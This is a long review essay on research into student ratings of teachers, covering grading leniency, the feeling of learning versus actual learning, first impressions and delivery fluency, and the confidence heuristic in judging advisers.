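Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, found a similar pattern among ordinary students. They studied students who entered Bocconi University in Milan in 1998. The university randomly assigned them to a class for each compulsory course, and all classes in a course on the same degree programme had the same syllabus and exam. The researchers judged the teaching in each class by its students' grades in later compulsory courses, adjusting for class size, the mix of students and the lecture timetable.

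Teachers whose students did better in later courses received worse ratings, while those whose students got high grades in the current course received better ones. The link with current grades is harder to interpret than at the academy, because Bocconi teachers usually marked their own students' papers and some may have marked generously. The difference between the best and worst teacher was again modest. In a 2011 draft, Braga and colleagues estimated it at 23% of a standard deviation in later grades and about 14 euros a month in starting salary.

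They explain the result with a model in which students rate a course by how much they benefited from it, minus the effort it took. In the model, good teachers demand more work, which weaker students find harder. A demanding teacher can therefore improve everyone's later grades and still leave the weaker students less satisfied. As the model predicts, ratings matched later results more closely in classes with more high scorers on the admission test.

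Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days. The questionnaire asked about the whole course, and students completed it before that day's lecture, so the weather could not have affected the teaching they were rating. Braga and colleagues take this as evidence that ratings partly express how students feel. The weather could shift every rating a little without hiding large differences between teachers, so the finding does not show that feelings outweigh everything else. But if the model is right, many students were honestly reporting that they had not enjoyed the course, and the university was wrong to treat their answers as a measure of teaching quality.

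More recently, Gilbert and Gilbert (2025), in *Student evaluations of teaching do not reflect student learning*, compared ratings of 160 courses at Ross University's veterinary school with students' scores in the same subjects on an external exam taken in their fifth semester. The rank correlation was −0.18. Ratings had a positive correlation of 0.35 with the median course grade. The exam is a good criterion because the school's own teachers neither set nor marked it. The comparison is weaker than the other two because it is between different courses, and some subjects may be both less popular and easier to score well in on the exam. It is therefore of little use for judging which of two teachers of the same subject is better.

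Kornell and Hausman (2016), in *Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?*, reviewed studies that measured learning both at the end of a course and in later courses. They found that teachers who contributed most to learning by the end of the course got high ratings, while those whose students did best later got relatively low ones. They suggest that some difficulties help students learn but make a course less pleasant. They would keep student ratings, but not as the only basis for judging teaching.

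### Learning and the feeling of learning

In the model of Braga and colleagues, students may know that they are learning but dislike the effort. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, found that effort can also make students believe they are learning less. They studied 149 students in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. In the twelfth week of term, they randomly divided each course into two groups. One group heard a lecture on static equilibrium while the other had an active class on it, and the groups swapped teaching methods for a class on fluids. Each of the two instructors taught both ways.

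The lecturer presented slides and solved example problems while students filled in a handout. In the active class, students had the same slides and handout but first tried the problems in small groups. The instructor walked around helping them and then gave the same solutions. At the end, students rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and took a 12-question test. The person who wrote the test had seen only a list of learning objectives, and neither instructor saw the test.

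After the active classes, students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test than after the lecture, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student from an active class did better than about 68% of those who had heard the lecture. Students also gave the lecture higher ratings for quality of instruction and were more inclined to want all their physics classes taught that way.

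Deslauriers and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *fluency*, or how easily people take in and understand something. Students feel they understand when an explanation is smooth and feel they are failing when they struggle with a problem. Of the 17 students interviewed afterwards, 15 found the active classes disjointed compared with the lecture, and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion. None complained about working in groups, so a dislike of group work probably isn't the explanation. The statistical evidence for fluency is weaker. Students who agreed that the instructor was "effective at teaching" felt they had learned more, and once the researchers took this answer into account, the type of class made no further difference to how much students felt they had learned. The researchers treat the answer as a measure of fluency, but a student who feels she has learned a lot has an obvious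 reason to call the instructor effective.

Students who already knew more physics judged their learning more accurately, much as the Bocconi classes with stronger students gave more accurate ratings. The Harvard students also had a harder task than those who watched Dr. Fox, because both of their classes taught them something and they took the survey before the test that would have shown them how much.

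The experiment is a limited guide to student ratings in general. The instructors made the lectures as fluent as they could, and students had only one active class each, late in a course that had been taught mostly through lectures. They took the test immediately afterwards, so it did not measure later learning. The researchers varied the teaching method, so the results do not show that students would misrank two lecturers, or two teachers who both run active classes. The clearest risk is to a teacher who switches from lectures to active classes in a department that judges its staff by their ratings.

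Experts can make a similar mistake. Matthew Inglis, a researcher in mathematics education, has described electronic proofs, which are on-screen presentations that guide students through a proof. Both students and experts liked them, but students learned less from them. The experts already understood the mathematics, so inexperience cannot explain their approval. They may have judged the presentations by how clear the proof seemed to them rather than to someone learning it.

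## Lenient grading and student ratings

University teachers grade the students who rate them, so they can reward those students as well as impress them. Dr. Fox had only his manner to win people over, but a teacher on an ordinary course can also raise everyone's marks without changing the lectures. A student who gives a high rating in return for a high grade may still know exactly how good the teaching was.

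Students who expect higher grades give higher ratings. In *Grading Leniency Is a Removable Contaminant of Student Ratings*, Greenwald and Gillmore (1997) measured the link in three samples of courses at the University of Washington. The link averaged 0.45 on the same scale as a correlation. Researchers have long agreed that it exists but disagree about its cause.

### Five explanations

Defenders of student ratings have an innocent explanation for the link between grades and ratings: good teachers help students learn more, and the students then earn higher grades and give higher ratings. Alternatively, students who are keen on studying in general or on a particular course may both work harder and appreciate the teacher more.

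The other two explanations are less flattering. People tend to take credit for success and blame circumstances for failure, so a student with a low grade may conclude that the teaching was poor. Or students may like a teacher who gives them a good grade, and give a good rating in return.

Greenwald and Gillmore looked for patterns that would distinguish between these explanations. They first compared students in the same class and found that those who expected higher grades gave higher ratings. Differences between teachers cannot explain this, since everyone in a class had the same teacher.

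They also asked students how their expected grade compared with their usual grades. This comparison predicted ratings much better than the expected grade itself did. General keenness does not explain this well, because a student who is always keen should do well in every course.

In 66 courses, researchers added questions about the legibility of the teacher's handwriting, the audibility of the teacher's voice and the quality of the classroom equipment. Students who expected higher grades gave higher scores on all three than their classmates did. Keen students may sit nearer the front, where they can see and hear better, but that would not explain their higher ratings of the equipment. This looks like a halo effect that begins with the student's own expected grade.

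Finally, students reported doing more work in courses where they expected lower grades. If grades reflected learning, and learning took work, they should have reported doing less work in those courses. Differences in how strictly teachers grade could explain the result, since students of strict graders have to work hard to avoid a very low grade.

| Explanation | Link within a class | Stronger link with grades relative to the student's usual ones | Halo on handwriting, voice and equipment | More work where grades are lower |
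|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good teaching raises both | No | No | No | No |
| Some students are keen in general | Yes | No | No | No |
| Some students are keen on this course | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Students blame teachers for low grades | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Students repay high grades | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last explanation predicts all four patterns, so Greenwald and Gillmore preferred it. They estimated that a teacher who raised grades from one standard deviation below the university's average to one standard deviation above it would move from about the 31st to the 69th percentile in student ratings.

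Herbert Marsh and Lawrence Roche objected that the study had measured expected grades instead of leniency and had inferred a cause from correlations. They also considered comparisons within a class irrelevant to whether lenient teachers get better ratings than strict ones. Greenwald and Gillmore replied that experiments were the best way to isolate leniency, and that several experiments in real classes had already shown that ratings changed with grades. Marsh and Roche thought those experiments were flawed too.

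The table also has a weakness, because it presents the explanations as alternatives when more than one could be true. Good teaching could account for part of the link between grades and ratings across courses, while blame produces the patterns within them. Only the workload pattern distinguishes repayment from blame, and it may partly reflect differences between subjects. A physics course can involve more work and have lower grades than a literature course without either teacher trying to win over students.

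As a remedy, Greenwald and Gillmore proposed adjusting ratings statistically for grades. In their example, the adjustment, which also allowed for class size, moved about a tenth of courses up or down by more than three deciles. If good teaching causes some of the link between grades and ratings, such an adjustment would penalise some teachers for teaching well.

### Satisfaction with the grade

*Students' Grade Satisfaction Influences Evaluations of Teaching*, by Kogan, Genetin and colleagues, uses individual data on 19,000 evaluations from 700 course sections at an American public university. The data make it possible to compare students in the same section, and to compare one student's ratings of several courses. Students in the same section have the same teacher, workload and grading standard, so none of these can explain why those with better grades give higher ratings. A student's general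 diligence is the same in all her courses, so it can't explain why she rates some higher than others.

They concluded that quality of instruction, workload, strict grading and students' choice of courses could not explain the link. It seemed to depend on whether students were satisfied with their grades, whatever the reason for the grades. So students were probably not rewarding leniency itself, but a lenient teacher could still benefit, because generous marking leaves more students satisfied, at least until they come to expect it. The comparisons also don't rule out that interest in a particular course explains part of the link, since a student who loves a subject may both do better in it and enjoy it more.

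In a randomised experiment, Kogan and colleagues then reminded students to focus on teaching and learning, and stressed how much the ratings mattered for the teacher's career. Neither message weakened the link between grades and ratings, which suggests that better instructions may not make ratings less dependent on grades.

A natural experiment better separates the effect of grades from that of students' keenness. In *Why do good performing students highly rate their instructors?*, Cho, Baek and Cho (2015) studied a college where chance determined which students could see their grades before rating the teacher. Students who did better than they had expected gave higher ratings, and those who did worse gave lower ones. Keen students would normally expect good grades, so keenness is a poor explanation for these differences. If students blamed the teacher for bad grades and took credit for good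 ones, that could explain the lower ratings but not the higher ones. Cho and colleagues describe the higher ratings as a psychological gift, but some students may have taken an unexpectedly good grade as evidence that the teaching had worked.

### How much a higher grade buys

Estimates vary on how much lenient grading raises student ratings. Berezvai, Lukáts and Molontay (2020) used four years of data from two Central European universities where students rate teachers after learning their final grades. Raising a student's grade by one step increased the rating by about 0.2 to 0.4 points.

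Garrouste and Le Saout (2019), in *Good teaching and good grades. Can you buy pedagogy?*, found a smaller effect in 97 courses over seven years at a French *grande école*, a selective college. They compared ratings of the same teacher giving the same course in different years, and also tried other statistical methods. When the average exam grade was one point higher out of 20, the average rating of the teacher's pedagogy was about 0.07 to 0.09 higher on a four-point scale. At that rate, a teacher would have to raise the average exam grade by about three points to gain a quarter of a point in ratings. But one point out of 20 is a small change, so the French and Central European results may be more similar than they appear.

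In some of the French courses, the teacher usually marked the exam and teaching assistants usually marked the coursework. Ratings of the teacher rose with exam grades but had no clear relation to coursework grades. If good grades raised ratings only by putting students in a good mood, coursework grades should have raised them too. The result fits better with students repaying the teacher for good grades, but it also fits with good teaching raising both grades and ratings, since the exam may be a better test of what the teacher taught.

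Garrouste and Le Saout also examined the timing of ratings. Students rated teachers lower just after the exam, and in one statistical model, ratings rose again once grades were out. The evidence for this rise is weak. The researchers did not know when grades came out and assumed they came out when most students filled in the form. From 2008, students had to complete the form before they could see their grades, so many late raters should not have known them. In the raw averages, the rise also began before the assumed release date.

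### Chocolate and cookies

Grades are hard to study as gifts because, unlike food, they also carry information about learning. In an experiment that Robert Youmans and Benjamin Jee published in 2007, an outside experimenter handed out rating forms in six discussion sections, offering chocolate to three of them beforehand. Students in those three sections gave ratings about 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale.

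Michael Hessler and colleagues (2018) randomly divided 118 German medical students into 20 groups for a session on emergency medicine, and gave ten of the groups access to chocolate cookies during the session. The same teachers taught all the groups. The students with cookies rated the teachers about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher. They also rated the identical course material higher. This resembles the halo effect on ratings of handwriting at Washington.

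Both experiments were small, with six groups in the first and 20 in the second. In the first, a stranger gave students the chocolate, so they had no favour to return to the teacher. That experiment is better evidence that a pleasant moment can raise ratings than that students repay gifts. Neither experiment shows how long the effect lasts or how it compares with the effect of a grade.

### The Wellesley grade cap

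In 2004, Wellesley College told its teachers to keep the average grade in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students no higher than 3.33, or a B+. Economics and most of the sciences already graded below that level, so the policy mainly affected the humanities and the other social sciences. *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) compares the departments that had to lower their grades with those that did not.

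Relative to other departments, grades in the affected departments fell by about 0.17 points, and students' ratings of their professors fell by 0.11 points on a four-point scale. The share of students who strongly recommended the professor fell by five percentage points, from 61%. A change in who responded cannot explain the fall, because nearly all students filled in the form, which they had to do to see their grades promptly.

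This is some of the best evidence that grades affect ratings, because the college imposed the change and had no reason to think teaching had become worse. Dividing the drop in ratings by the drop in grades gives about 0.65 rating points per grade point, more than in the Central European study. Students may have resented a visible and unpopular rule as well as their lower grades, so the ratio may overstate how much one teacher would gain by quietly marking more generously.

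Enrolment in the courses under the cap also fell, by an average of 51 students per department each semester, while enrolment in advanced courses, which had no cap, did not change noticeably. The number of students majoring in an affected department fell by about eight.

The cap lowered some students' grades more than others'. In the affected departments, Black students' grades fell by 0.36 points, and the grades of students with very low verbal test scores fell by 0.30. Butcher and colleagues point out that this could have happened simply because earlier grades were bunched near the top, which hid differences in performance.

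### Do ratings make teachers lenient?

Stroebe (2016) argues in *Why Good Teaching Evaluations May Reward Bad Teaching* that student ratings reward bad teaching. American students' grades have risen for decades while the time they spend studying has fallen. He attributes much of this to universities' use of ratings in decisions about staff. Teachers feel pressure to offer the entertaining courses, light work and high grades they believe students prefer.

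The timing partly supports Stroebe. Grades rose by about 0.10 to 0.15 points per decade from the 1980s, when, as he notes, universities made student ratings a standard way to evaluate teachers. But grades had already risen steeply in the 1960s. They also rose in American high schools, where student ratings of teachers have been less common. *Easy A's, Less Pay* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2026) puts the increase since the mid-1980s at 0.48 points in high schools and 0.35 in colleges. Something other than ratings must have caused a good part of the increase.

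Stroebe also relies on the finding that students of highly rated teachers do worse in later courses, which he takes as a sign of lenient grading. Lenient grading cannot explain Carrell and West's results, because teachers had little chance to favour their own students under the Air Force Academy's marking system.

Teachers also have other reasons to grade leniently. Wellesley's departments lost students when their grades fell, and a small department that loses too many may face cuts. In 1996, Cornell University began publishing the median grade in each course. More students then chose leniently graded courses, which accelerated grade inflation. A low grade is also harder to justify to a student for an essay than for a wrong answer in mathematics, and some teachers may raise grades to avoid complaints. The evidence that lenient teachers get better ratings is therefore much stronger than the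 evidence that teachers become lenient to get them. To show that motive, researchers would need to find teachers whose ratings suddenly began to count for promotion and see whether the grades they gave rose.

### What leniency costs students

Lenient grading can harm the students who seem to benefit from it. Denning and colleagues studied high school teachers in Los Angeles and Maryland. They measured how far each teacher's grades exceeded what students' test scores and other characteristics would predict. They separately measured how readily teachers gave a passing grade to students who would otherwise fail.

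Students whose mathematics and English teachers were on average one standard deviation more lenient scored about 0.02 standard deviations lower on the next year's tests. They were also less likely to finish high school, by 0.8 percentage points in Los Angeles and 0.1 in Maryland. Extrapolating from earnings in the first six years after high school, the researchers estimate that a teacher who is one standard deviation more lenient reduces their students' combined lifetime earnings by $213,872 for each year of teaching.

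Leniency at the pass mark, by contrast, raised the graduation rate by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points and made students less likely to repeat a year. The benefits went mostly to weaker students. Getting a D instead of an F may keep a struggling student in school, whereas an easy A gives a capable student less reason to study.

Teachers who graded more generously on average also tended to be less effective at raising test scores, with correlations of −0.41 in Los Angeles and −0.31 in Maryland. This makes it harder to separate the effects of leniency and weaker teaching. The study did not examine student ratings, so it cannot show why teachers were lenient. Denning and colleagues also cite a study by Insler and colleagues of college students at the US Naval Academy, which assigns instructors at random. Students whose instructors gave higher grades tended to do worse in follow-on courses.

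### Current limits on top grades

Several American universities are trying to limit high grades. Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 in May 2026 to cap A grades in each course at 20% of students plus four, according to Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*. A class of ten could have six As, and a lecture course of 150 could have 34. The cap takes effect in autumn 2027, but The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms* (2026) reports that the dean of undergraduate education has urged teachers to follow it a year early.

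In April 2026, a Yale committee recommended an average grade of 3.0 or some other college-wide standard, according to a Crimson article in the UCLA Faculty Association's *Will Harvard Continue to Lead the Charge?* (2026). By November, Yale was considering a cap on As, according to The College Fix's *Yale proposal to cap A grades could pit students against each other* (2026). Princeton once aimed to limit As to 35% of grades in each department. It dropped the policy in 2014 after a committee found that the ceilings worked as quotas and made the campus more competitive, according to The Daily Princetonian (2026).

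Harvard's committee called grade inflation a collective-action problem, because a teacher who grades strictly when others don't is at a disadvantage. A cap that covers nearly every course reduces this disadvantage. If the Wellesley results are a guide, ratings will fall in the courses that have to cut their As the most, and a department that compares this year's ratings with last year's could mistake the fall for worse teaching. Teachers will still have some room to please students, because Harvard will not limit A-minuses.

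## Delivery, appearance and first impressions of speakers

Students start judging a teacher long before they receive grades. In the early 1990s, the psychologists Nalini Ambady and Robert Rosenthal found that strangers who watched less than a minute of silent video of a teacher could predict fairly well the teacher's end-of-term ratings from students. Other researchers have since examined whether such impressions also predict how much students learn.

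### Thin slices of teaching

Ambady and Rosenthal (1993), in *Half a Minute*, cut three silent ten-second clips from each videotape of 13 graduate students teaching undergraduate classes. Nine undergraduates rated the teacher in each clip on 15 qualities, including warmth, confidence and competence. The average of all these ratings correlated at 0.76 with the end-of-term ratings from the teachers' own students. Apparent optimism (0.84) and confidence (0.82) were the best predictors, while apparent honesty (0.32) was much weaker. Ambady later told Harvard Magazine (2001) that she had not expected any results.

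A second study of 13 high school teachers used their principal's ratings instead and found a correlation of 0.68. When Ambady and Rosenthal shortened the clips to five and two seconds, the correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.71. They found no significant difference between clip lengths, although with so few teachers they could easily have missed one.

The small samples also make the main result imprecise. With 13 teachers, the 95% interval around 0.76 runs from about 0.36 to 0.92. Staff at the university's teaching centre had also deliberately picked tapes of teachers with a wide range of student ratings, which raises a correlation just as range restriction lowers it. And 0.76 is the figure for nine judges together. Their combined ratings had a reliability of 0.85, but a single judge's had only 0.36, so one judge's ratings would have had a correlation of about

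0.76 × √(0.36/0.85) ≈ 0.49.

By Dunlap's formula, a single stranger comparing two of these 13 teachers would pick the one with the better student ratings about two times in three. In *Prediction of students' evaluations from brief instances of professors' nonverbal behavior*, Babad, Avni-Babad and Rosenthal filmed professors in 67 courses and found that nine-second clips could also predict student ratings.

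The more serious objection is that the criterion was itself a rating. If students and strangers both respond to a confident manner, they can agree closely and both be wrong about the teaching. Ambady and Rosenthal acknowledged that student achievement, adjusted for ability, might be the best criterion, but said such data were very hard to get. They cited Cohen's 1981 meta-analysis, among other work, as evidence that student ratings were valid, but the later corrections to his figure weaken that defence.

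The results also don't show that students make up their minds in the first half-minute. A teacher who seems confident in one clip probably seems confident all term, so the correlation could be just as high if students revised their opinion every week.

### First impressions and measured learning

*Who sees the most?* (Begrich, Fauth and Kunter, 2020) checked ratings of teachers against a test of their pupils' learning. The study used videos of 23 German primary school classes (431 pupils) whose teachers had taught the same standardised unit on why things float or sink. Pupils had taken a test on the topic before and after the unit, as well as tests of intelligence and general science knowledge. Three groups of nine people (psychology students, pupils aged 13 to 15, and education researchers) watched 30 seconds of each teacher and rated how well the teacher made pupils think, managed the class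 and supported pupils who needed help.

After adjustment for pupils' earlier knowledge and ability, eight of the nine sets of ratings predicted how much a class learned. The researchers' ratings of classroom management accounted for 42% of the differences between classes, and the other sets for between 10% and 24%. These percentages have wide margins of error because there were only 23 classes. Begrich and colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach significance in the expected direction.

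This is the best evidence that a brief impression can contain information about learning, but it may not be evidence about style. One of the classroom management items was how rarely interruptions occurred. An orderly class is part of what good teaching is supposed to achieve, so viewers who saw one were seeing a result of the teaching, whereas Ambady and Rosenthal's silent clips showed only the teacher. The ratings also showed signs of a halo effect. The psychology students' ratings of the three aspects of teaching correlated with one another at 0.72 to 0.83, compared with 0.28 to 0.67 for trained observers who had watched the full lessons.

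Preeti Samudra and colleagues separated first impressions from later teaching in *No Second Chance to Make a First Impression*. College students watched an instructor give a good or bad self-introduction, then a good or bad lesson. Lesson quality influenced learning the most. Both the lesson and the introduction affected ratings of the instructor, but the introduction's effect was small, according to the University of Michigan's *Good first impression of teachers matter less than lesson quality*. By the same account, the instructor in the bad lesson stumbled over information and lost his or her place in the slides. Those are faults of delivery as much as of content, so the experiment leaves open how much a halting delivery harms learning.

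### Smooth and halting lectures

Shana Carpenter and her colleagues have studied how an instructor's delivery affects students' learning and their judgments of it since 2013. In their first experiments, an instructor explained a scientific concept for about a minute. In one video she stood upright and spoke smoothly to the camera. In the other she gave the same explanation hunched over her notes, with stumbles and awkward pauses. Students gave the smooth version an average rating of 4.2 out of 5 and the halting version 1.5. Those who saw the smooth version expected to remember about twice as much as they did, while the others predicted their scores quite accurately. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they remembered.

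But almost anyone can pay attention for a minute, and a longer halting lecture might lose its audience. *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors* (Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, 2016) therefore used a 22-minute animated lecture on signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from noise. Students heard the instructor but never saw her. Both versions had the same slides and script, and only her voice differed. *The Impact of Lecture Fluency and Technology Fluency on Students' Online Learning* (Witherby and Carpenter, 2022) had other students watch the same lecture on their own computers, where their attention could wander more easily. All five experiments used a 20-question test.

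| Experiment | Students | Test taken | Predicted score, smooth / halting | Actual score, smooth / halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and colleagues, first | 70 | Immediately | 62% / 62% | 66% / 65% |
| Carpenter and colleagues, second | 102 | After 10 minutes | 44% / 48% | 56% / 62% |
| Carpenter and colleagues, third | 91 | Next day | 63% / 57% | 60% / 52% |
| Witherby and Carpenter, first | 112 | Immediately | 53% / 48% | 61% / 54% |
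| Witherby and Carpenter, second | 214 | Immediately | 54% / 52% | 56% / 55% |

Only the difference in next-day test scores was statistically significant. The average of the five differences, weighted by precision, favors the smooth version by about 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly −2 to 5. These experiments suggest that delivering this lecture smoothly may help students learn a little, but is unlikely to help them a lot. Delivery had a much bigger effect on ratings, with students in every experiment rating the smooth instructor's effectiveness between 0.5 and 1.3 standard deviations higher.

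Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, found no difference in learning between fluent and halting versions of a 31-minute lecture, either immediately or a day later. The next-day result above may therefore not mean that students forget a halting lecture faster.

The students in Toftness's experiments did believe they had learned more from the smooth lecture, as in the one-minute study. Students could see the instructor in both cases, so seeing her may affect this belief more than the lecture's length does. With the voice-only lecture, most students said they had based their predictions on other things, such as the difficulty of the material. In Carpenter's third experiment, only 12 students had relied heavily on the smooth instructor when making their predictions, and they overestimated their scores.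 The wording of the question also mattered. In that experiment and both online ones, students who heard the smooth version felt they had learned the material better but did not predict significantly higher scores.

In *Effects of lecture fluency and instructor experience on students' judgments of learning* (2020), Carpenter's team also told students beforehand that the instructor was either experienced or inexperienced, which had no significant effect. The smooth delivery again raised students' estimates of their learning but not their test scores. It also made them more interested in the material and more willing to attend class. This may be an important benefit that the test scores don't measure, because students in an experiment have to sit through a lecture they might skip in a real course.

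### Whether a test is coming

In the 22-minute experiments, all the students knew they would take a test. In the Dr. Fox experiments, lively delivery stopped raising test scores when students expected a reward for correct answers. Carpenter's students may likewise have made themselves listen to the halting instructor because they expected a test. Neither her 2016 experiments nor the online ones included students who expected no test, so they cannot show whether expecting one had this effect.

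In the Dr. Fox research, students with an incentive gave the lively lecturer higher ratings only for enthusiasm. But Carpenter's students also rated the smooth instructor as more knowledgeable, organised and prepared. They had less at stake, since they received course credit whatever their score. Their inference was also reasonable, because a lecturer who keeps stumbling is often badly prepared, and they could not have known that the hesitations were deliberate.

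### When halting speech harms learning

Miko Wilford, who had worked on the 2013 study, tried to replicate it in three new experiments. Students who watched a smooth lecturer expected to remember more, and did (Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues, 2020, *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*).

*Gender Bias Interacts With Instructor Disfluency to Negatively Affect Student Evaluations* (LaPaglia, Miller and Protexter, 2022) found the same benefit for learning with a six-minute lecture on cocoa. The 72 students answered an average of 7.4 out of 10 questions correctly after the smooth version and 6.5 after the halting one. LaPaglia and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Carpenter's because they disrupted the speech, whereas she mainly changed posture and eye contact. That explanation is incomplete, since the versions of Carpenter's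 22-minute lecture differed only in the voice. But LaPaglia's halting speakers rushed some sentences, skipped back and forth between slides and coughed into the microphone. Delivery that bad can make the content hard to follow, and students who give it low ratings for that reason are responding to substance.

A man and a woman each recorded both versions. Students rated the two equally, at 4.11 out of 5, when they spoke smoothly. When they spoke haltingly, the man received 2.44 and the woman 1.61. LaPaglia and colleagues suspect that students blamed the woman's stumbles on a lack of ability and the man's on circumstances such as too little time to prepare. But there was only one speaker of each gender, so the difference could also come from how these two people performed their stumbles.

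It is also unclear how well these results apply to ordinary teachers, since few lecture as badly as the instructors in the halting versions. Serra and Magreehan surveyed students in a real course instead, in *Instructor Fluency Correlates with Students' Ratings of Their Learning and Their Instructor*. Students who found their instructor more fluent gave higher ratings to both the instructor and their own learning. A survey like this cannot show whether fluency caused the higher ratings.

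### Good-looking teachers

A teacher's looks seem less relevant to learning than a clear voice. Ambady and Rosenthal had two people rate each teacher's attractiveness from a still image. Among the 13 university teachers, attractiveness correlated with student ratings at 0.32, or 0.14 after controlling for the teacher's manner. Among the high school teachers, it correlated with the principal's ratings at −0.18. With samples this small, none of these correlations can be distinguished from zero.

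In 2005, Daniel Hamermesh and Amy Parker published a much larger study, of 463 courses at the University of Texas at Austin. Six students rated the teachers' looks from photographs. Better-looking teachers received higher ratings from their classes, and the difference was larger for men than for women. The classes had known these teachers for a whole term, so a lack of other information is unlikely to explain why looks affected the ratings. But students may pay more attention to a good-looking teacher and learn more as a result, or good-looking people may be more confident in front of a class. Hamermesh and Parker thought it was probably impossible to separate such effects from discrimination.

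Looks may also affect thin-slice ratings. In an earlier study, Begrich and colleagues found that viewers' ratings of teaching correlated highly with their ratings of the teacher's attractiveness. It is therefore unclear how much of what viewers notice in 30 seconds is specific to teaching.

### Picking winners from silent video

In music, sound seems to be the substance and appearance the style. In 2013 Chia-Jung Tsay tested whether people judge performances that way, using recordings from ten international classical competitions, mostly for piano. According to *When eyes outvote ears*, a later paper, she first offered people a bonus for guessing the winner from three finalists and let them choose the type of recording. Most (58.5%) chose sound alone, and 27.4% chose video with sound, even though choosing it reduced the bonus.

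She then gave other participants six-second clips. Those who watched silent video picked the winner close to half the time, compared with one in three by chance. Those who heard the sound did no better than chance, whether they were professional musicians or novices.

Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018), in *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*, repeated the experiment with a large sample and got the same result. When they replaced the clips with others from comparable performances, people choosing between performers did no better than chance, and sometimes worse. With performances that differed more clearly in quality, people judged best when they could hear the music, and they performed at chance with silent video.

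The failure with new clips shows the limits of Tsay's large sample of participants. Extra participants make it more certain that silent video helps with these ten competitions, but provide little evidence about other competitions. Sound was also at a disadvantage because every finalist in an international competition plays extremely well (range restriction), and small differences are hard to hear in six seconds.

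Tsay's criterion has the same weakness as Ambady and Rosenthal's, because it was the verdict of juries who had watched the performers. The silent video may have helped people guess which performer had impressed the jury visually, who may not have been the one who played best.

### When to count what the eye sees

A jury may be right to respond to a musician's movement. *Sight-over-sound effect depends on interaction between evaluators' musical experience and auditory-visual integration*, a 2025 study of Japanese brass band competitions, cites evidence that gestures with no direct effect on the sound can still change how expressive a performance seems. The length of a percussionist's stroke can also change how long a note appears to last. Musicians regard body movement as an important part of performance. Movement is part of the substance if a competition is meant to find the soloist audiences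 will most enjoy watching and hearing, but an orchestra that wants only the best sound has good reason to hold auditions behind a screen.

Teaching is harder to divide in this way, because a lecturer's manner can affect learning. A university that wants to reward learning should count a lecturer's manner only as much as it affects learning, but ratings can give it far more weight. Witherby and Carpenter describe an experiment by Sanchez and Khan in which students learned equally well from a native English speaker and a speaker with a foreign accent, but rated the native speaker the more effective teacher.

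## Confident witnesses, advisers and pundits

Jurors and investors often have no independent way to check what a witness or adviser tells them, so many treat the speaker's confidence as a sign of accuracy or knowledge. Psychologists call this the *confidence heuristic*. Whether it works depends on the speaker's *calibration*, which is how closely their stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it will rain on about seventy of them.

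### When confidence deserves weight

Suppose two friends disagree about whether a shop opens on Sundays. One is sure, and she is right 90% of the time when she is sure. The other is guessing, and his guesses are right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that she is right and he is wrong is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. She is therefore right in 0.36/0.42, or about 86%, of their disagreements, so it would be foolish to ignore her confidence.

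If she sounded just as sure but was right only 60% of the time, they would be equally likely to be right when they disagreed. The heuristic works only when confidence rises with knowledge, which is most likely when speakers have some idea of how much they know and want the listener to get the right answer.

*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) points out that in many earlier experiments the confident speakers were both more persuasive and more accurate, so listeners may have been right to follow them. In some of those experiments, advisers earned a reward when the listener answered correctly, but many professional advisers earn money when clients follow their advice, whether or not it is correct. Other experiments therefore vary confidence while keeping accuracy the same.

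### Two equally accurate advisers

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chance that each of 24 stocks would rise. The advisers predicted the same direction for every stock and were right about 18 of them, but one was 15 percentage points more confident. If the moderate adviser gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the extreme adviser gave it 80%. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated, so the extra confidence was unjustified. Two-thirds of the students would rather have hired the extreme adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). Students also tended to think the extreme adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had made more correct predictions.

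The students may have had a better reason than the confidence heuristic for preferring the extreme adviser. When a stock moved as predicted, the extreme adviser's estimate was closer to the outcome, because 80% is closer to 100% than 65% is. A student who compared the advisers stock by stock would have found the extreme one closer on 18 of the 24. This method ignores how much worse the extreme adviser's mistakes were, but it does use the track record.

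The overconfidence was also hard to detect. Suppose the moderate adviser was 75% sure on average and the extreme adviser 90% sure. A record of 18 correct predictions out of 24 is only about nine times as likely for someone who is right 75% of the time as for someone who is right 90% of the time. A statistician would find that decent evidence, but a student keeping a rough tally could easily miss it. As Sah and colleagues note, the students also seem to have had no money at stake.

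Price and Stone found some evidence that students who enjoy thinking hard more strongly preferred the extreme adviser. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, report that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation was highly certain. The results may differ because people who enjoy thinking don't necessarily question their first impressions.

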